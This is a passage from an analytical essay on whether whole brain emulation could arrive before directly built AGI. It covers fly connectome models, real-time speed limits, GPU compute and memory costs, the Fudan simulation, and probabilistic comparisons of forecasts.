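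For Eon's fly, a decisive control would change only the brain and keep the body and all the hand-set links the same. The company could test the real wiring, a set of shuffled versions and the three-line script on tasks that the script should get wrong. One task might offer a dusty fly sugar mixed with something bitter, though the researchers would first need to see what real flies do. With five shuffled versions, the real wiring would score highest or lowest by luck one time in three, and with 39, one time in 20. Eon would also have to report how much information passes from the brain to the body. If it is only one number, as in the odour experiment, the test can show only that the number is right.

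### Adding the nerve cord

The nerve cord was the most obvious thing missing from Eon's fly, and researchers now have two connectomes that include it. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* describes the female one and suggests that much of a fly's behaviour comes from local loops, in which sensors in one part of the body mostly affect muscles or organs nearby. In The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals*, one scientist says the longer connections give these loops "gentle nudges". A model of the brain alone would leave out many of these loops.

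Muñoz Arias ran both the female and male fly connectomes as networks of about 160,000 spiking neurons in virtual bodies. Sugar on the mouthparts made the virtual fly extend its proboscis, and when he pushed a leg joint, the leg pushed back. But the fly couldn't hold itself up, and with all six legs on the ground it tipped over instead of walking. In the air, it tipped past 45 degrees within about a quarter of a second. It could walk or fly properly only with an engineered controller, which the connectome could steer.

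He also replaced the fly's muscles with simulated motors, springs and artificial muscles. The leg still resisted being pushed in 39 of 40 combinations, but walking speed ranged from about 5 to 14 millimetres a second, depending on how quickly the motors or muscles could respond. This is encouraging for putting an emulated brain in a robot, because it suggests that simple reflexes can tolerate a change of hardware. Skilled movement, however, would need retuning or relearning.

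It is hard to tell whether the brain or the body caused the failures. The brain model simplifies neurons and synapses in the same way as Shiu's, and it leaves out most of the direct electrical links between neurons. But the virtual body is also inaccurate. In free flight, its rotation slowed by half in about half a wingbeat, compared with about two wingbeats for a real fly. A correct brain might fail to balance a body that moves wrongly, so researchers would have to check the body against real flies before using it to test the brain.

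Hand-set connections can also hide a missing pathway. Real flies extend the proboscis when they step in sugar, but in both new studies the signal from the feet never reached the motor neuron that extends it. According to Eon's post, sugar on its fly's legs activates taste neurons in the brain. If Eon's software makes that link directly, its fly can feed correctly even though the real route from leg to brain is missing.

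### A human brain that runs too slowly

A human emulation in a robot would have to keep up with the real world, a problem the virtual fly avoids. Large brain simulations usually run much more slowly than a brain because today's computers are too slow. At a real-time factor of 1/120, one second of brain activity takes two minutes to simulate, so an emulation would need two minutes to reach for a cup, a movement that normally takes a second.

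An arm bolted to a table could work that slowly if nothing else moved, but a walking robot would fall before the emulation could react. If a robot's centre of mass is a metre above its feet and it starts to tip, a lean of one degree will grow to about 20 degrees in 1.2 seconds unless something corrects it. In that time the emulation would have experienced 10 milliseconds, which is less than a signal takes to travel from a person's brain to their legs.

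The robot could have its own fast controllers, as Eon's fly does. People already drive Mars rovers this way, sending instructions that take minutes to arrive and leaving onboard software to avoid rocks. The emulation could then tell the robot to fetch something, but it would be a poor nurse or electrician, because a reaction that takes a human a quarter of a second would take the emulation 30 seconds.

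In a virtual world, the programmers can slow down gravity and everything else by the same factor as the emulation. The cup then falls at what seems to the emulation like normal speed, so the emulation can learn to catch it. But a 16-hour day in that world would take 80 days outside it, and a year at school would take 120 years. The emulation could write a report for people outside if they were willing to wait, but ten seconds of conversation would take 20 minutes. An emulation that ran in real time would have none of these problems.

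### Reading movement and speech

Brain-computer interfaces, which connect electrodes in a person's brain to a computer, give some idea of how hard it would be to turn an emulation's activity into words and movement. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported using 256 electrodes to record from the speech area of a man's brain as he tried to talk. Motor neurone disease had made his speech unintelligible to most people. Software turned the signals into text at about 32 words a minute and got 97.5% of the words right, from a vocabulary of 125,000.

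By 2025, a Stanford-led team had decoded sentences that people only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy. Another group had used recordings from 192 electrodes to let a paralysed man fly a virtual drone by trying to move three groups of fingers.

An emulated brain's activity should be much easier to read than a living brain's, because its builders could record every neuron without noise or surgery. Human volunteers can say what they were trying to do, which gives the decoding software examples to learn from. A working emulation could do the same, but a faulty one might not be able to.

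These decoders can also hide faults, much as Eon's body controllers can. The Davis system used a language model to choose likely words, so it could produce a sensible sentence from slightly wrong signals. When the same group turned brain activity directly into sound in 2025, with a delay of about 25 milliseconds, listeners understood roughly 60% of the words. Anyone testing an emulation would need to examine its motor signals before a language model corrected them, or they might attribute the decoder's sentences to the emulated brain.

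### Robots run by trained AI

Engineers can design directly trained AI to respond as quickly as a robot needs. In Helix, which the company Figure announced in February 2025, a large model interprets the scene and the instructions seven to nine times a second, and a much smaller one controls a humanoid robot's upper body 200 times a second. An emulation's builders can't make the brain smaller in this way, because it would no longer be a copy of the original.

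Two months later, the company Physical Intelligence released π0.5, a model for controlling robots. Robots running it tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data. That data included about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in about 100 homes, plus data from other robots and the web. The robots still made mistakes, and tidying a kitchen is far from doing any job a person can do. But they worked in real time in unfamiliar rooms, which no emulated brain has done.

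Researchers can also borrow from the fly without copying its brain. In *FlyCNS*, Zhang, Lin and Lu (2026) trained a controller for a simulated four-legged robot in which each leg did some of its own processing and sent messages to a central coordinator. They took one figure from the fly's connectome, a 55:45 split between messages going up to the coordinator and messages coming down. With a quarter of the usual communication, the robot scored 0.88 for following commands, compared with 0.55 when it sent messages on a fixed schedule. An ordinary controller with no limit on communication scored 0.93. The 55:45 split is so close to even that it is hard to say how much the fly contributed, and the work is a modest example of brain-like AI.

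Zhang and colleagues gave each controller about 206 million rounds of practice, which would be 48 days of experience at 50 rounds a second. Ordinary software can get through that quickly by running many copies of the virtual robot at once, but an emulation at 1/120 of real time would need almost 16 years. The emulation might need far less practice, because an adult brain already knows how to walk and use its hands. This is the best argument that emulation has an advantage in controlling a body. Everyday skills that people learn in childhood have long been hard for robots. But the emulation would keep this advantage only if its body were enough like a person's for the old skills to carry over, and if the emulation ran fast enough to use them.

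The need for a body gives directly built AI an advantage in physical work. That advantage matters much less if AGI is defined by cognitive work, because an emulation could do that work from a virtual room with a desk and a keyboard.

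## The computing power an emulation needs and what it would cost to run

An emulation at a virtual desk could do office work only if a computer could run it fast enough, at a price somebody would pay. Even a single, very expensive copy would meet the definition of AGI, but the price affects how much work emulations could do. The earlier estimate, that an emulation would cost tens to hundreds of times as much as a person, assumes software far more efficient than any that exists.

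### Counting the operations

Engineers often measure computing power in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs each second. If a simulation updates everything at regular intervals, it needs:

FLOP/s = updates per second × neurons × (operations per neuron + synapses per neuron × operations per synapse)

Zanichelli and colleagues consider two cases, both updated about 10,000 times a second. The first uses leaky integrate-and-fire point neurons, with synapses whose effect rises and fades after each spike. The second divides each neuron into five compartments with their own ion channels, and its synapses briefly weaken or strengthen with use.

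The table is based on an assumed 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, or about 2,000 synapses per neuron. The four operations for a simple synapse are an illustrative assumption, half the number for a more complex synapse.

| | Point neurons | Five-compartment neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per neuron, per update | 4 | 345 |
| Operations per synapse, per update | 4 | 8 |
| FLOP/s for all neurons | 3.4 × 10^15 | 3.0 × 10^17 |
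| FLOP/s for all synapses | 6.8 × 10^18 | 1.4 × 10^19 |
| Total FLOP/s | 6.8 × 10^18 | 1.4 × 10^19 |

The totals are close because synapses account for at least 98% of the computation in both cases. Using 100 compartments per neuron instead of five would raise the total only to about 2 × 10^19.

Most of this work is wasted, because a typical synapse might receive one spike a second and has nothing to do for nearly all of its 10,000 updates. The 2008 roadmap from the Future of Humanity Institute includes a cheaper formula, which updates neurons at every step but deals with synapses only when a spike arrives:

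FLOP/s = N × u/Δt + N × p × F × d

Here N is the number of neurons, u the operations per update and Δt the time between updates. Each neuron has p synapses and fires F times a second, and delivering a spike to a synapse takes d operations. With u = 4, p = 2,000, F = 1 and d = 2, the point-neuron model needs about 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about 1,800 times less than the figure in the table. This works because the effects of simple synapses add together, so the program can keep a running total for each neuron.

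The more complex synapses can't share a total, because each has its own recent history. But the program can skip a synapse until a spike arrives, then calculate how far it has recovered. That takes about 100 operations per spike, instead of 80,000 operations a second. The neurons change continuously and still need regular updates, but the five-compartment total falls to about 3.2 × 10^17 operations a second, 44 times less. The saving would be smaller in a brain that fired faster.

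None of these figures includes long-term learning, which an AGI would need. A rough 2026 estimate, made with an AI model's help, suggests that learning would about double the arithmetic. A complete virtual body would add little by comparison, around 10^14 FLOP/s by the roadmap's estimate.

### The 2008 roadmap and Carlsmith's estimate

The roadmap's estimates run from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s because it covers so many levels of detail. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* (2015) lists the roadmap's figures for three levels and reports that the roadmap's workshop participants thought these the most plausible.

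| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Predicted year, $1 million of ordinary computers | Predicted year, supercomputer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology, which adds the electrical behaviour of each part of a cell | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |
| Metabolome, which adds the cell's chemistry | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 |

A supercomputer first reached 10^18 FLOP/s on the standard test in 2022, three years after the first forecast date for supercomputers. That is a good hardware forecast over 14 years, but it covers only when computers could do the arithmetic.

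The five-compartment model falls between the first two rows. The roadmap's electrophysiology figure is much higher mainly because it allows for about 10,000 compartments per neuron. Modelling ion channels usually takes 1,200 operations per compartment per millisecond, so the compartments alone would require about 10^21 FLOP/s. If fine branches turn out to matter, an emulation would therefore need around 100 times as much computing power.

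Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how much computing would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain. After consulting more than 30 experts, he concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not enough, given the right software. He put the chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. The five-compartment total in the first table is 14,000 times his 10^15 FLOP/s figure.

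As in Byrnes's *Pong* example, copying a mechanism takes more computation because the copy has to reproduce details that make no difference to the result. The five-compartment model uses 80,000 operations a second for a synapse that passes on one spike in that time. Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations a second, spread over 170 trillion synapses, allows about six operations a second for each.

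But Carlsmith assumes that somebody has already written or trained this efficient software, and he warns that doing so may be very hard. Emulation avoids the need to find it but uses more computing power, which is reasonable if the software is hard to find and computing is cheap. Even less computing power than Carlsmith estimates might be enough, since the most efficient way to do a task may not resemble the brain's at all.

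### Why memory limits simulations more than arithmetic

A computer also has to store the state of every synapse and move it to the processor whenever it changes. Each synapse in the five-compartment model takes about 16 bytes, so 170 trillion synapses take 2.7 petabytes (2.7 million gigabytes). Simulating learning would roughly double this.

Large simulations now run mostly on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. Nvidia's H100 GPU, introduced in 2022, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. It can read about 3 terabytes a second from that memory and do 67 trillion ordinary operations a second. The next table shows how many H100s the five-compartment model would need for each job if it doesn't learn and its neurons fire once a second.

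| Job | Updating every synapse at every step | Updating synapses only when spikes arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 209,000 | 4,800 |
| Storing the synapses | 34,000 | 34,000 |
| Reading the synapses | 9 million | 12,000–36,000 |

If an emulation updated every synapse at regular intervals, it would need more than 40 times as many chips for reading memory as for arithmetic. Updating synapses only when spikes arrive removes most of that work, but the chips still have to store every synapse, even inactive ones. Reading also remains a problem because the spikes require data from scattered memory addresses, which might limit a GPU to 10–30% of its top reading speed. If neurons fired three times a second, reading could again require more chips than storage.

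Zanichelli and colleagues compare the human model with Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s, which could in theory exceed 10^20 FLOP/s. An emulation couldn't reach that speed, because it relies on parts of the chip that multiply large, regular tables of numbers, as AI models do. Brain simulations are irregular and have to use the chip's general-purpose parts, which would give 100,000 H100s about 6.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or half of what the model needs with regular updates.

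The links between chips are another limit. A neuron's synapses may be spread over many GPUs, so each spike must travel to all of them, and every GPU must wait for the others before starting the next step. Sending larger messages less often helps, but spikes that arrive late can change which neurons fire next.

These problems have grown because peak arithmetic speed has increased about threefold every two years, while memory speed has increased 1.6 times and the speed of links between chips 1.4 times. At those rates, after a decade arithmetic is about 240 times as fast, memory about ten times and links about five times.

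In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a model with 100 billion neurons and a million billion synapses on 27 processors. Storing the connections would have taken about 10,000 terabytes of memory, more than he had, so the program regenerated them at each step, and one second of activity took 50 days to simulate. This method works only if a formula can produce the wiring, whereas an emulation would have to store the wiring of a real brain.

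### The Fudan simulation

The largest test of the hardware is the Fudan University simulation. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes running its 86 billion point neurons on 14,012 GPUs with 16 gigabytes of memory each. The simulation fell short of a minimal emulation because its wiring came from MRI scans of one author's brain. The scans gave only the rough strength of the links between 23,863 blocks of tissue, so the program chose the individual connections at random to match those strengths.

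The speed depended on how often the neurons fired.

| Average firing rate | Clock time for one second of brain activity | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|
| 7 spikes a second | 65 seconds | 1/65 |
| 15 spikes a second | 78.8 seconds | 1/79 |
| 30 spikes a second | 118.8 seconds | 1/119 |

The often-quoted 1/120 is therefore the slowest result. Neurons fired more than four times as often at the highest rate as at the lowest, but the run took less than twice as long. Most of the run time at the lowest rate must therefore have gone to work that doesn't depend on spikes, such as updating neurons and synchronizing the GPUs.

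Arithmetic probably took up very little of the 65 seconds needed to simulate one second of brain activity at the lowest firing rate. If updating a neuron took 50 operations and delivering a spike took two, simulating that second would need about 5 × 10^15 operations. Even if each GPU could do only a trillion operations a second, which is low for such chips, the GPUs together could have done about 180 times that many in 65 seconds.

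The model had 47.8 trillion synapses, about 28% of the 170 trillion in the calculations above, and even that may overstate the number of connections. Neurons had an average of 1,000 inputs in the cortex and 100 in the cerebellum, and adding up the regions gives only about 24 trillion. The reported total is almost exactly twice this, perhaps because Lu and colleagues counted two types of receptor at each connection. They acknowledge that real neurons can have as many as 10,000 synapses and that limits on memory and communication forced them to use fewer. They also left out learning and the delays before signals arrive.

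The team adjusted the model to match MRI recordings of the same person's brain at rest, with an average correlation of 0.93. To simulate him rating pictures in the scanner, the team fed the model signals fitted to his visual cortex, and the correlation across the brain fell to 0.52. The model's activity also predicted his ratings moderately well, with a correlation of 0.575 over 30 pictures.

This is weak evidence that the model works like a brain, because the researchers fitted it using a much smaller network of 200 million neurons with 100 synapses each. They report that larger networks gave very similar MRI signals. If so, the MRI test can hardly distinguish a network with 0.2% of a brain's neurons from a full-sized one. The simulation is much better evidence about hardware, because it shows that thousands of GPUs can exchange spikes on this scale.

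### What an hour of emulated thought would cost

One emulation, including learning, would need about 20,000 H100s, according to the rough 2026 estimate. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, running it would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year if it ran constantly. A government or a large AI company could afford one.

The GPU count depends almost entirely on memory. The estimate starts from 3 to 5 petabytes of state, which would require 37,500 to 62,500 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Removing many of the weakest synapses and then rounding brings the count down to 20,000.

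| State to store | H100s | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 petabyte, after removing most synapses | 12,500 | $25,000 |
| 2 petabytes, after removing fewer | 25,000 | $50,000 |
| 3 petabytes | 37,500 | $75,000 |
| 5 petabytes | 62,500 | $125,000 |

Nobody has tested whether a detailed brain model still works after losing half or more of its synapses. It would also be odd to spend $100 billion tracing a brain's wiring and then discard most of it. If the synapses are kept, a better estimate of the running cost is $75,000 to $125,000 an hour.

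Schons also estimates that a human brain would need 20,000 GPUs, but he assumes the simplest possible neurons and expects the chips to spend most of their time moving data. He estimates that a fairly simple neuron needs 1 to 100 kilobytes of memory. For 86 billion neurons, that means about 1,000 to 108,000 H100s, so the two estimates agree largely by coincidence.

Speed is even more uncertain. The 2026 estimate assumes that an emulation would run at one to five times human speed. Each of the 20,000 GPUs would hold 4.3 million neurons and need about 11 microseconds for the arithmetic to update them. At five times human speed, each step could take no more than 20 microseconds in total. At ten times, the limit would be 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the arithmetic.

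The Fudan model took 65,000 microseconds to compute each step, which covered one millisecond of simulated time. To run in real time with steps of 0.1 milliseconds, an emulation would have to compute each step in 100 microseconds, 650 times faster, with several times as many synapses. H100s are better chips than the ones Fudan used, and more efficient software would help, but no one has shown that the two together would be enough.

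To compare the cost with that of other ways of doing the same work, suppose someone needs a 2,000-word memo that takes an expert four hours at $200 an hour. A leading AI model costs $10–30 per million tokens (short pieces of text), and the memo is about 3,000 tokens long.

| Who writes the memo | Cost |
|---|---|
| AI model, counting only the memo's text | $0.03–0.09 |
| AI model that also writes 30,000 tokens of reasoning | $0.33–0.99 |
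| Human expert | $800 |
| Emulation on 20,000 H100s, at five times human speed | $32,000 |
| Same emulation, at human speed | $160,000 |
| Emulation on 62,500 H100s, at human speed | $500,000 |
| Emulation on 20,000 H100s, at 1/65 of human speed | $10.4 million |

The comparison leaves out the cost of checking the AI model's memo, which may be necessary. Half an hour of an expert's time would add $100, but the total would still be far below the cost of an emulation. If no AI model could do the work, a customer could still hire a person for much less than an emulation would cost. An emulation would have to offer something a person can't, such as working five times as fast or being in many places at once.

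### Whether emulations could become cheap

Proponents can reply that hardware gets cheaper. To match an expert's rate, the cost of running an emulation at human speed would have to fall by a factor of 200, from $40,000 an hour to $200. If chip prices stayed the same and emulations sped up at the same rate as chips' arithmetic, that would take about ten years, or about 23 if they sped up at the same rate as memory. On either trend, emulations would eventually cost less than people.

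Cheaper chips would do little to help emulations catch up with AI, because they would also make AI models cheaper. The 20,000 GPUs needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, at 8 to 16 GPUs per copy. AI models may keep growing, which would narrow the gap because brains stay the same size, but 20,000 GPUs could still run 200 copies of a future model that needed 100 GPUs per copy.

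Specialised chips could help emulations more than AI. Neuromorphic chips keep memory next to the circuits that use it and do most of their work only when spikes arrive. The brain uses about 20 watts, whereas 20,000 H100s would draw around 14 million watts, so hardware could become much more efficient. Intel's Hala Point, one of the largest neuromorphic systems, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Matching a human brain would take 75 of these systems by neuron count, but more than 1,300 by synapse count.

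Lu and colleagues doubt that current neuromorphic systems could handle the brain's irregular long-range connections. These chips also work best with simple neuron models and struggle to run detailed ion-channel models. Designers would also have to know which details matter before building them into silicon. If point neurons were enough, specialised chips might well make an emulation cheaper than a person. Making it cheaper than an AI model would be much harder, since engineers can build specialised chips for AI models too.

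Hanson's economy of emulations depends on copying. Once one skilled person has been scanned, a company could run thousands of copies without educating any of them. Copying would also spread the cost of the scan. At Schons's figure of $100 billion for a connectome, each of 2,000 copies would bear $50 million of it. But copying would not spread the running costs. At $40,000 an hour, each copy would cost about $350 million a year to run, seven times its share of the scan.

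Copies could share the list of which neurons connect to which, but that list takes up only about a quarter of the 16 bytes stored for each synapse. The rest would differ as soon as the copies had different experiences. According to a forecast for the scenario *AI 2027*, the world will have AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. Together they could run 2,000 emulations if each needed 20,000 chips, or 640 if each needed 62,500. Copying therefore can't produce Hanson's economy until each copy is far cheaper to run.

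Simplifying the model is the most promising way to achieve that, but simplifying only the neurons wouldn't be enough. Izhikevich devised a neuron model that needs 13 operations per millisecond instead of 1,200 and still reproduces a wide range of firing patterns. Combined with updating synapses only when a spike arrives, it would cut the total arithmetic from 3.2 × 10^17 to about 1.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s. But the synapses would take up as much memory as before, so the emulation would need nearly as many GPUs.

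A bigger saving would come from distillation, which means training a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation. If the distilled version needed only Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, 15 H100s could do the arithmetic for $30 an hour. It would then cost less than an expert and about as much as a leading AI model, so distillation is the reply most likely to change the ranking. However, 15 H100s hold only 1.2 terabytes, or about one byte for every 140 synapses in the original brain, so the smaller network would have to omit nearly all the detail the scan recorded.

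Nobody knows whether a neural network could learn to imitate an emulation. Imitating a few seconds of behaviour might be fairly easy, especially if the network could learn from the spikes in each brain region as well as from what the emulation said and did. Learning how a person's beliefs and skills change over years might require running the full emulation for years. Ten years of experience would cost $3.5 billion at $40,000 an hour, and a possibly conscious person would have to live through that decade to produce training data. The resulting network would be a simulation of the emulation, produced by the same kind of training as any other AI model.

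## When each could arrive

Computing will get cheaper, so an emulation that hardly anyone could afford to run today might be affordable by the time someone can build it. Published dates for a human emulation range from the late 2040s into the next century, while dates for AGI range from 2027 to about 2050. The forecasters aren't all predicting the same event, and some of their dates hold only if an earlier step succeeds.

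### Forecasts for emulation

Schons gives some of the earliest dates, guessing in 2026 that the first convincing mouse emulation could arrive in the 2030s and the first human one by the late 2040s. He calls these timelines optimistic and says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. His dates also depend on somebody first emulating a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a young zebrafish's, which he thinks could happen in three to eight years. He expects the first emulations to be generic, which is all that AGI requires.

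Schons's date for a mouse emulation, the 2030s, is hard to reconcile with the statement in his guide that recording a whole mouse brain may not be possible until late this century, if ever. An emulation in the 2030s would therefore have to infer from preserved tissue how most of the mouse's neurons behave, an approach he calls speculative.

The Allen Institute wrote in May 2026 that a human emulation is probably a few decades away, and gave the same estimate of three to eight years for the fly and the zebrafish. Its article adds little independent evidence, because it describes the report that Schons led and quotes one of his co-authors.

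Eon Systems wants to emulate a mouse brain by about 2028. A US government programme aims only to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse wiring map by 2033. To meet its target, Eon would have to map a mouse brain far faster than that, or use the word "emulation" loosely, as it did with "uploaded" when describing its fly.

An often-quoted median of 2064 comes from Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. He wrote a program that imagined 100,000 possible futures. In each one, it

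1. picked a level of detail at random, which set how much computing an emulation would need;
2. picked a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion and a future path for computer prices, which together gave the year when the project could afford the hardware;
3. picked a year within the next three decades when large-scale scanning research would begin, then added about ten years for scanning and a much more uncertain time for the neuroscience;
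4. took the latest of the three dates, because an emulation needs all three.

Among the simulated futures in which emulation arrived, it came before 2053 in a quarter, before 2064 in half and before 2080 in three quarters. It came before 2040 in only 2.4%. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In a fifth of all the futures, computers never became good enough, and the median date of 2064 excludes those.

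The result depends heavily on computer prices. An earlier version used different price data and gave 2059. In *Computing Cost Floor Soon* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson objected that it assumed prices would soon reach a floor. Sandberg also tried a steady exponential trend with no floor, which moved the median to 2115 because the curve followed the slower long-term trend and missed the faster progress after 2000. He warns that the model mostly combines his own guesses.

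Hanson's forecast is vaguer. According to AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, he guesses that emulation will be possible within a century, and in 2024 he still expected emulations to arrive before any other cheap AGI.

### What neuroscientists expect

Neuroscientists expect to wait longer. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them between August and October 2024. All but 33 came from the abstract lists of a computational neuroscience conference, and those 33 had published on how brains store memories. The survey asked when somebody would have emulated at least one worm, one mouse and one human. These are the median answers:

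| | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The 2125 estimate for humans is imprecise because respondents had to choose the nearest year from a list that went from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. An answer of 2125 could therefore mean anything from about 2110 to 2137. Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the others replied. The invitation described a survey about the neuroscience of memory and didn't mention emulation, so enthusiasm for uploading probably didn't affect who answered.

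The survey also defined emulation more strictly than AGI requires, as a digital brain whose behaviour nobody could distinguish from the original's. Such a copy would need the original's memories, and respondents were unsure whether a preserved brain contains enough information for that. About 70% agreed that long-term memories depend mainly on connections and synaptic strengths. But respondents' median estimate of the chance of being able to emulate an animal's long-term memory from its preserved brain was only 40%, or 62% if researchers had also recorded from that animal's brain cells. When asked how likely it was that a preserved brain would keep enough information to decode any memories at all, many gave answers around 10% and others around 75%.

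A generic emulation could therefore arrive well before 2125. The neuroscientists also answered before Google released PATHFINDER, which made tracing look much cheaper. But their median is about 75 years later than Schons's date, and these changes seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### Forecasts for AGI

The slowest of the main AGI forecasts comes from a panel of AI experts surveyed in April and May 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on other questions, gave a median of 2047.

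Under this demanding definition, the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour. AI would presumably match ordinary people sooner.

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expect AGI earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 they gave it a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033. By late July, the median on Metaculus's question list was October 2032. Metaculus's definition of AGI includes general robotic abilities, so the date could be too late for an AI that only does cognitive work. But the definition doesn't require long independent projects or new scientific insights, so an AI might also meet it too easily.

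The fastest forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather use it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They changed their forecast after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

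An AI that can replace AI researchers isn't necessarily AGI, since it might still be a poor lawyer or teacher, but it would probably bring AGI closer by working on whatever was missing. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of such an AI arriving in 2027 at slightly under 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is more sceptical, citing internal data from OpenAI and Google in which AI handles much shorter research tasks than benchmarks suggest. He says the length of the tasks OpenAI's systems could complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* predicted.

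| Forecaster | When | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eon Systems | 2026 | Mouse emulation | About 2028 |
| Schons | 2026 | Fly or zebrafish emulation | 2029–2034 |
| Schons | 2026 | Mouse emulation | 2030s, or up to ten years later |
| Schons | 2026 | Generic human emulation | Late 2040s, or 20–50 years later |
| Allen Institute | May 2026 | Human emulation | A few decades away |
| Sandberg | 2014 | Human emulation, if it ever arrives | Median 2064 |
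| Neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | 2024 | Human emulation that behaves just like the original | Median 2125 |
| Hanson, as reported by AISafety.info | Order restated in 2024 | Human emulation | Within a century, before other cheap AGI |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can replace human AI researchers | 2027 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | AGI, including robotics | Median 2032 |
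| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI better than most professionals, at limited cost | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

### The chance that emulation comes first

The medians alone suggest that AGI will come first, but most of the forecasts are wide enough to overlap. To estimate the chance that emulation comes first, we need a probability for every year from each forecast. The table below gives the cumulative chances used here, with probability spread evenly between the listed years. An asterisk marks a figure assumed for this example.

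| Forecast | Chance of arrival by the end of each year |
|---|---|
| Fast AGI, based on AI Futures | 50% by 2028\*, 80% by 2035\*, 95% by 2050\* |
| Middle AGI, based on Metaculus in February | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033, 75% by 2045\*, 90% by 2065\* |
| Slow AGI, from the Forecasting Research Institute | 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065, 80% by 2100 |
| Emulation, based on Schons | 0% by 2040\*, 50% by 2050\*, 75% by 2070\*, 100% by 2100\* |
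| Emulation, based on Sandberg | 0% by 2029\*, 2.4% by 2039, 25% by 2053, 50% by 2064, 75% by 2080, 90% by 2100 |
| Emulation, based on the neuroscientists | 0% by 2045\*, 10% by 2075, 50% by 2125 |

The slow AGI figures combine the institute's two answers. The experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance by 2039, so the overall chance by 2039 is 80% of 25%, or 20%. The last 5% in the fast forecast and the last 10% in the middle forecast are the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century.

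The chance that emulation comes first this century is then the sum, over every year y to 2100, of:

(chance that emulation arrives in y) × (chance that AGI hasn't arrived by the middle of y)

Multiplying the two assumes that the dates are independent. For example, Schons's spread gives emulation a 5% chance of arriving in 2045. The slow forecast gives a 70% chance that AGI hasn't arrived by the middle of that year. So 2045 contributes 5% of 70%, or 3.5 percentage points. Adding up all the years gives this total for Schons and slow AGI:

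| Years | Chance that emulation arrives | Average chance that AGI hasn't | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2041–2050 | 50% | 69.1% | 34.5 points |
| 2051–2070 | 25% | 47.1% | 11.8 points |
| 2071–2100 | 25% | 28.6% | 7.1 points |
| Total | 100% | | About 53% |

The same calculation for the other combinations gives:

| Emulation forecast | Fast AGI | Middle AGI | Slow AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schons | 8% | 19% | 53% |
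| Sandberg | 6% | 15% | 42% |
| Neuroscientists | 2% | 4% | 10% |

Which would arrive first is a close call only if AGI is slow and emulation arrives on Schons's or Sandberg's date, and both dates rest on the assumption that emulation will work. Schons's row is based on a 50% chance that emulation arrives by his optimistic date and on certainty that it works by 2100. Someone who gave emulation only a 60% chance of ever working would have to multiply the 53% by 0.6, which gives 32%.

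In the slow column, AGI also has to meet a stricter standard than emulation. An emulation could cost 200 times as much as an expert at today's prices, but the panel's definition of AGI allows only five times as much. The definition also requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation, which an emulation of a typical donor wouldn't do. If emulation had to meet the same definition, its chance of coming first would be much lower.

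### Why the dates move together

The arrival dates of emulation and directly built AGI are linked. Emulation needs AI to trace neurons, correct tracing errors and predict how cells behave from their structure. Both routes also need better chips.

Emulation has its best chance of coming first if AGI is late. But if AGI is late because AI or chips have stopped improving, emulation will probably be late too. If slow progress in AI delayed every date in Schons's range for emulation by ten years, the chance that emulation arrives before slow AGI would fall from 53% to 40%.

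Governments could delay AGI with little effect on emulation by restricting the largest AI models but still letting laboratories use small programs that trace neurons. A stall caused by missing ideas might also help emulation if money and researchers moved into emulation, as Koene hopes. Emulation is therefore most likely to come first if general AI stalls but useful AI tools keep improving.

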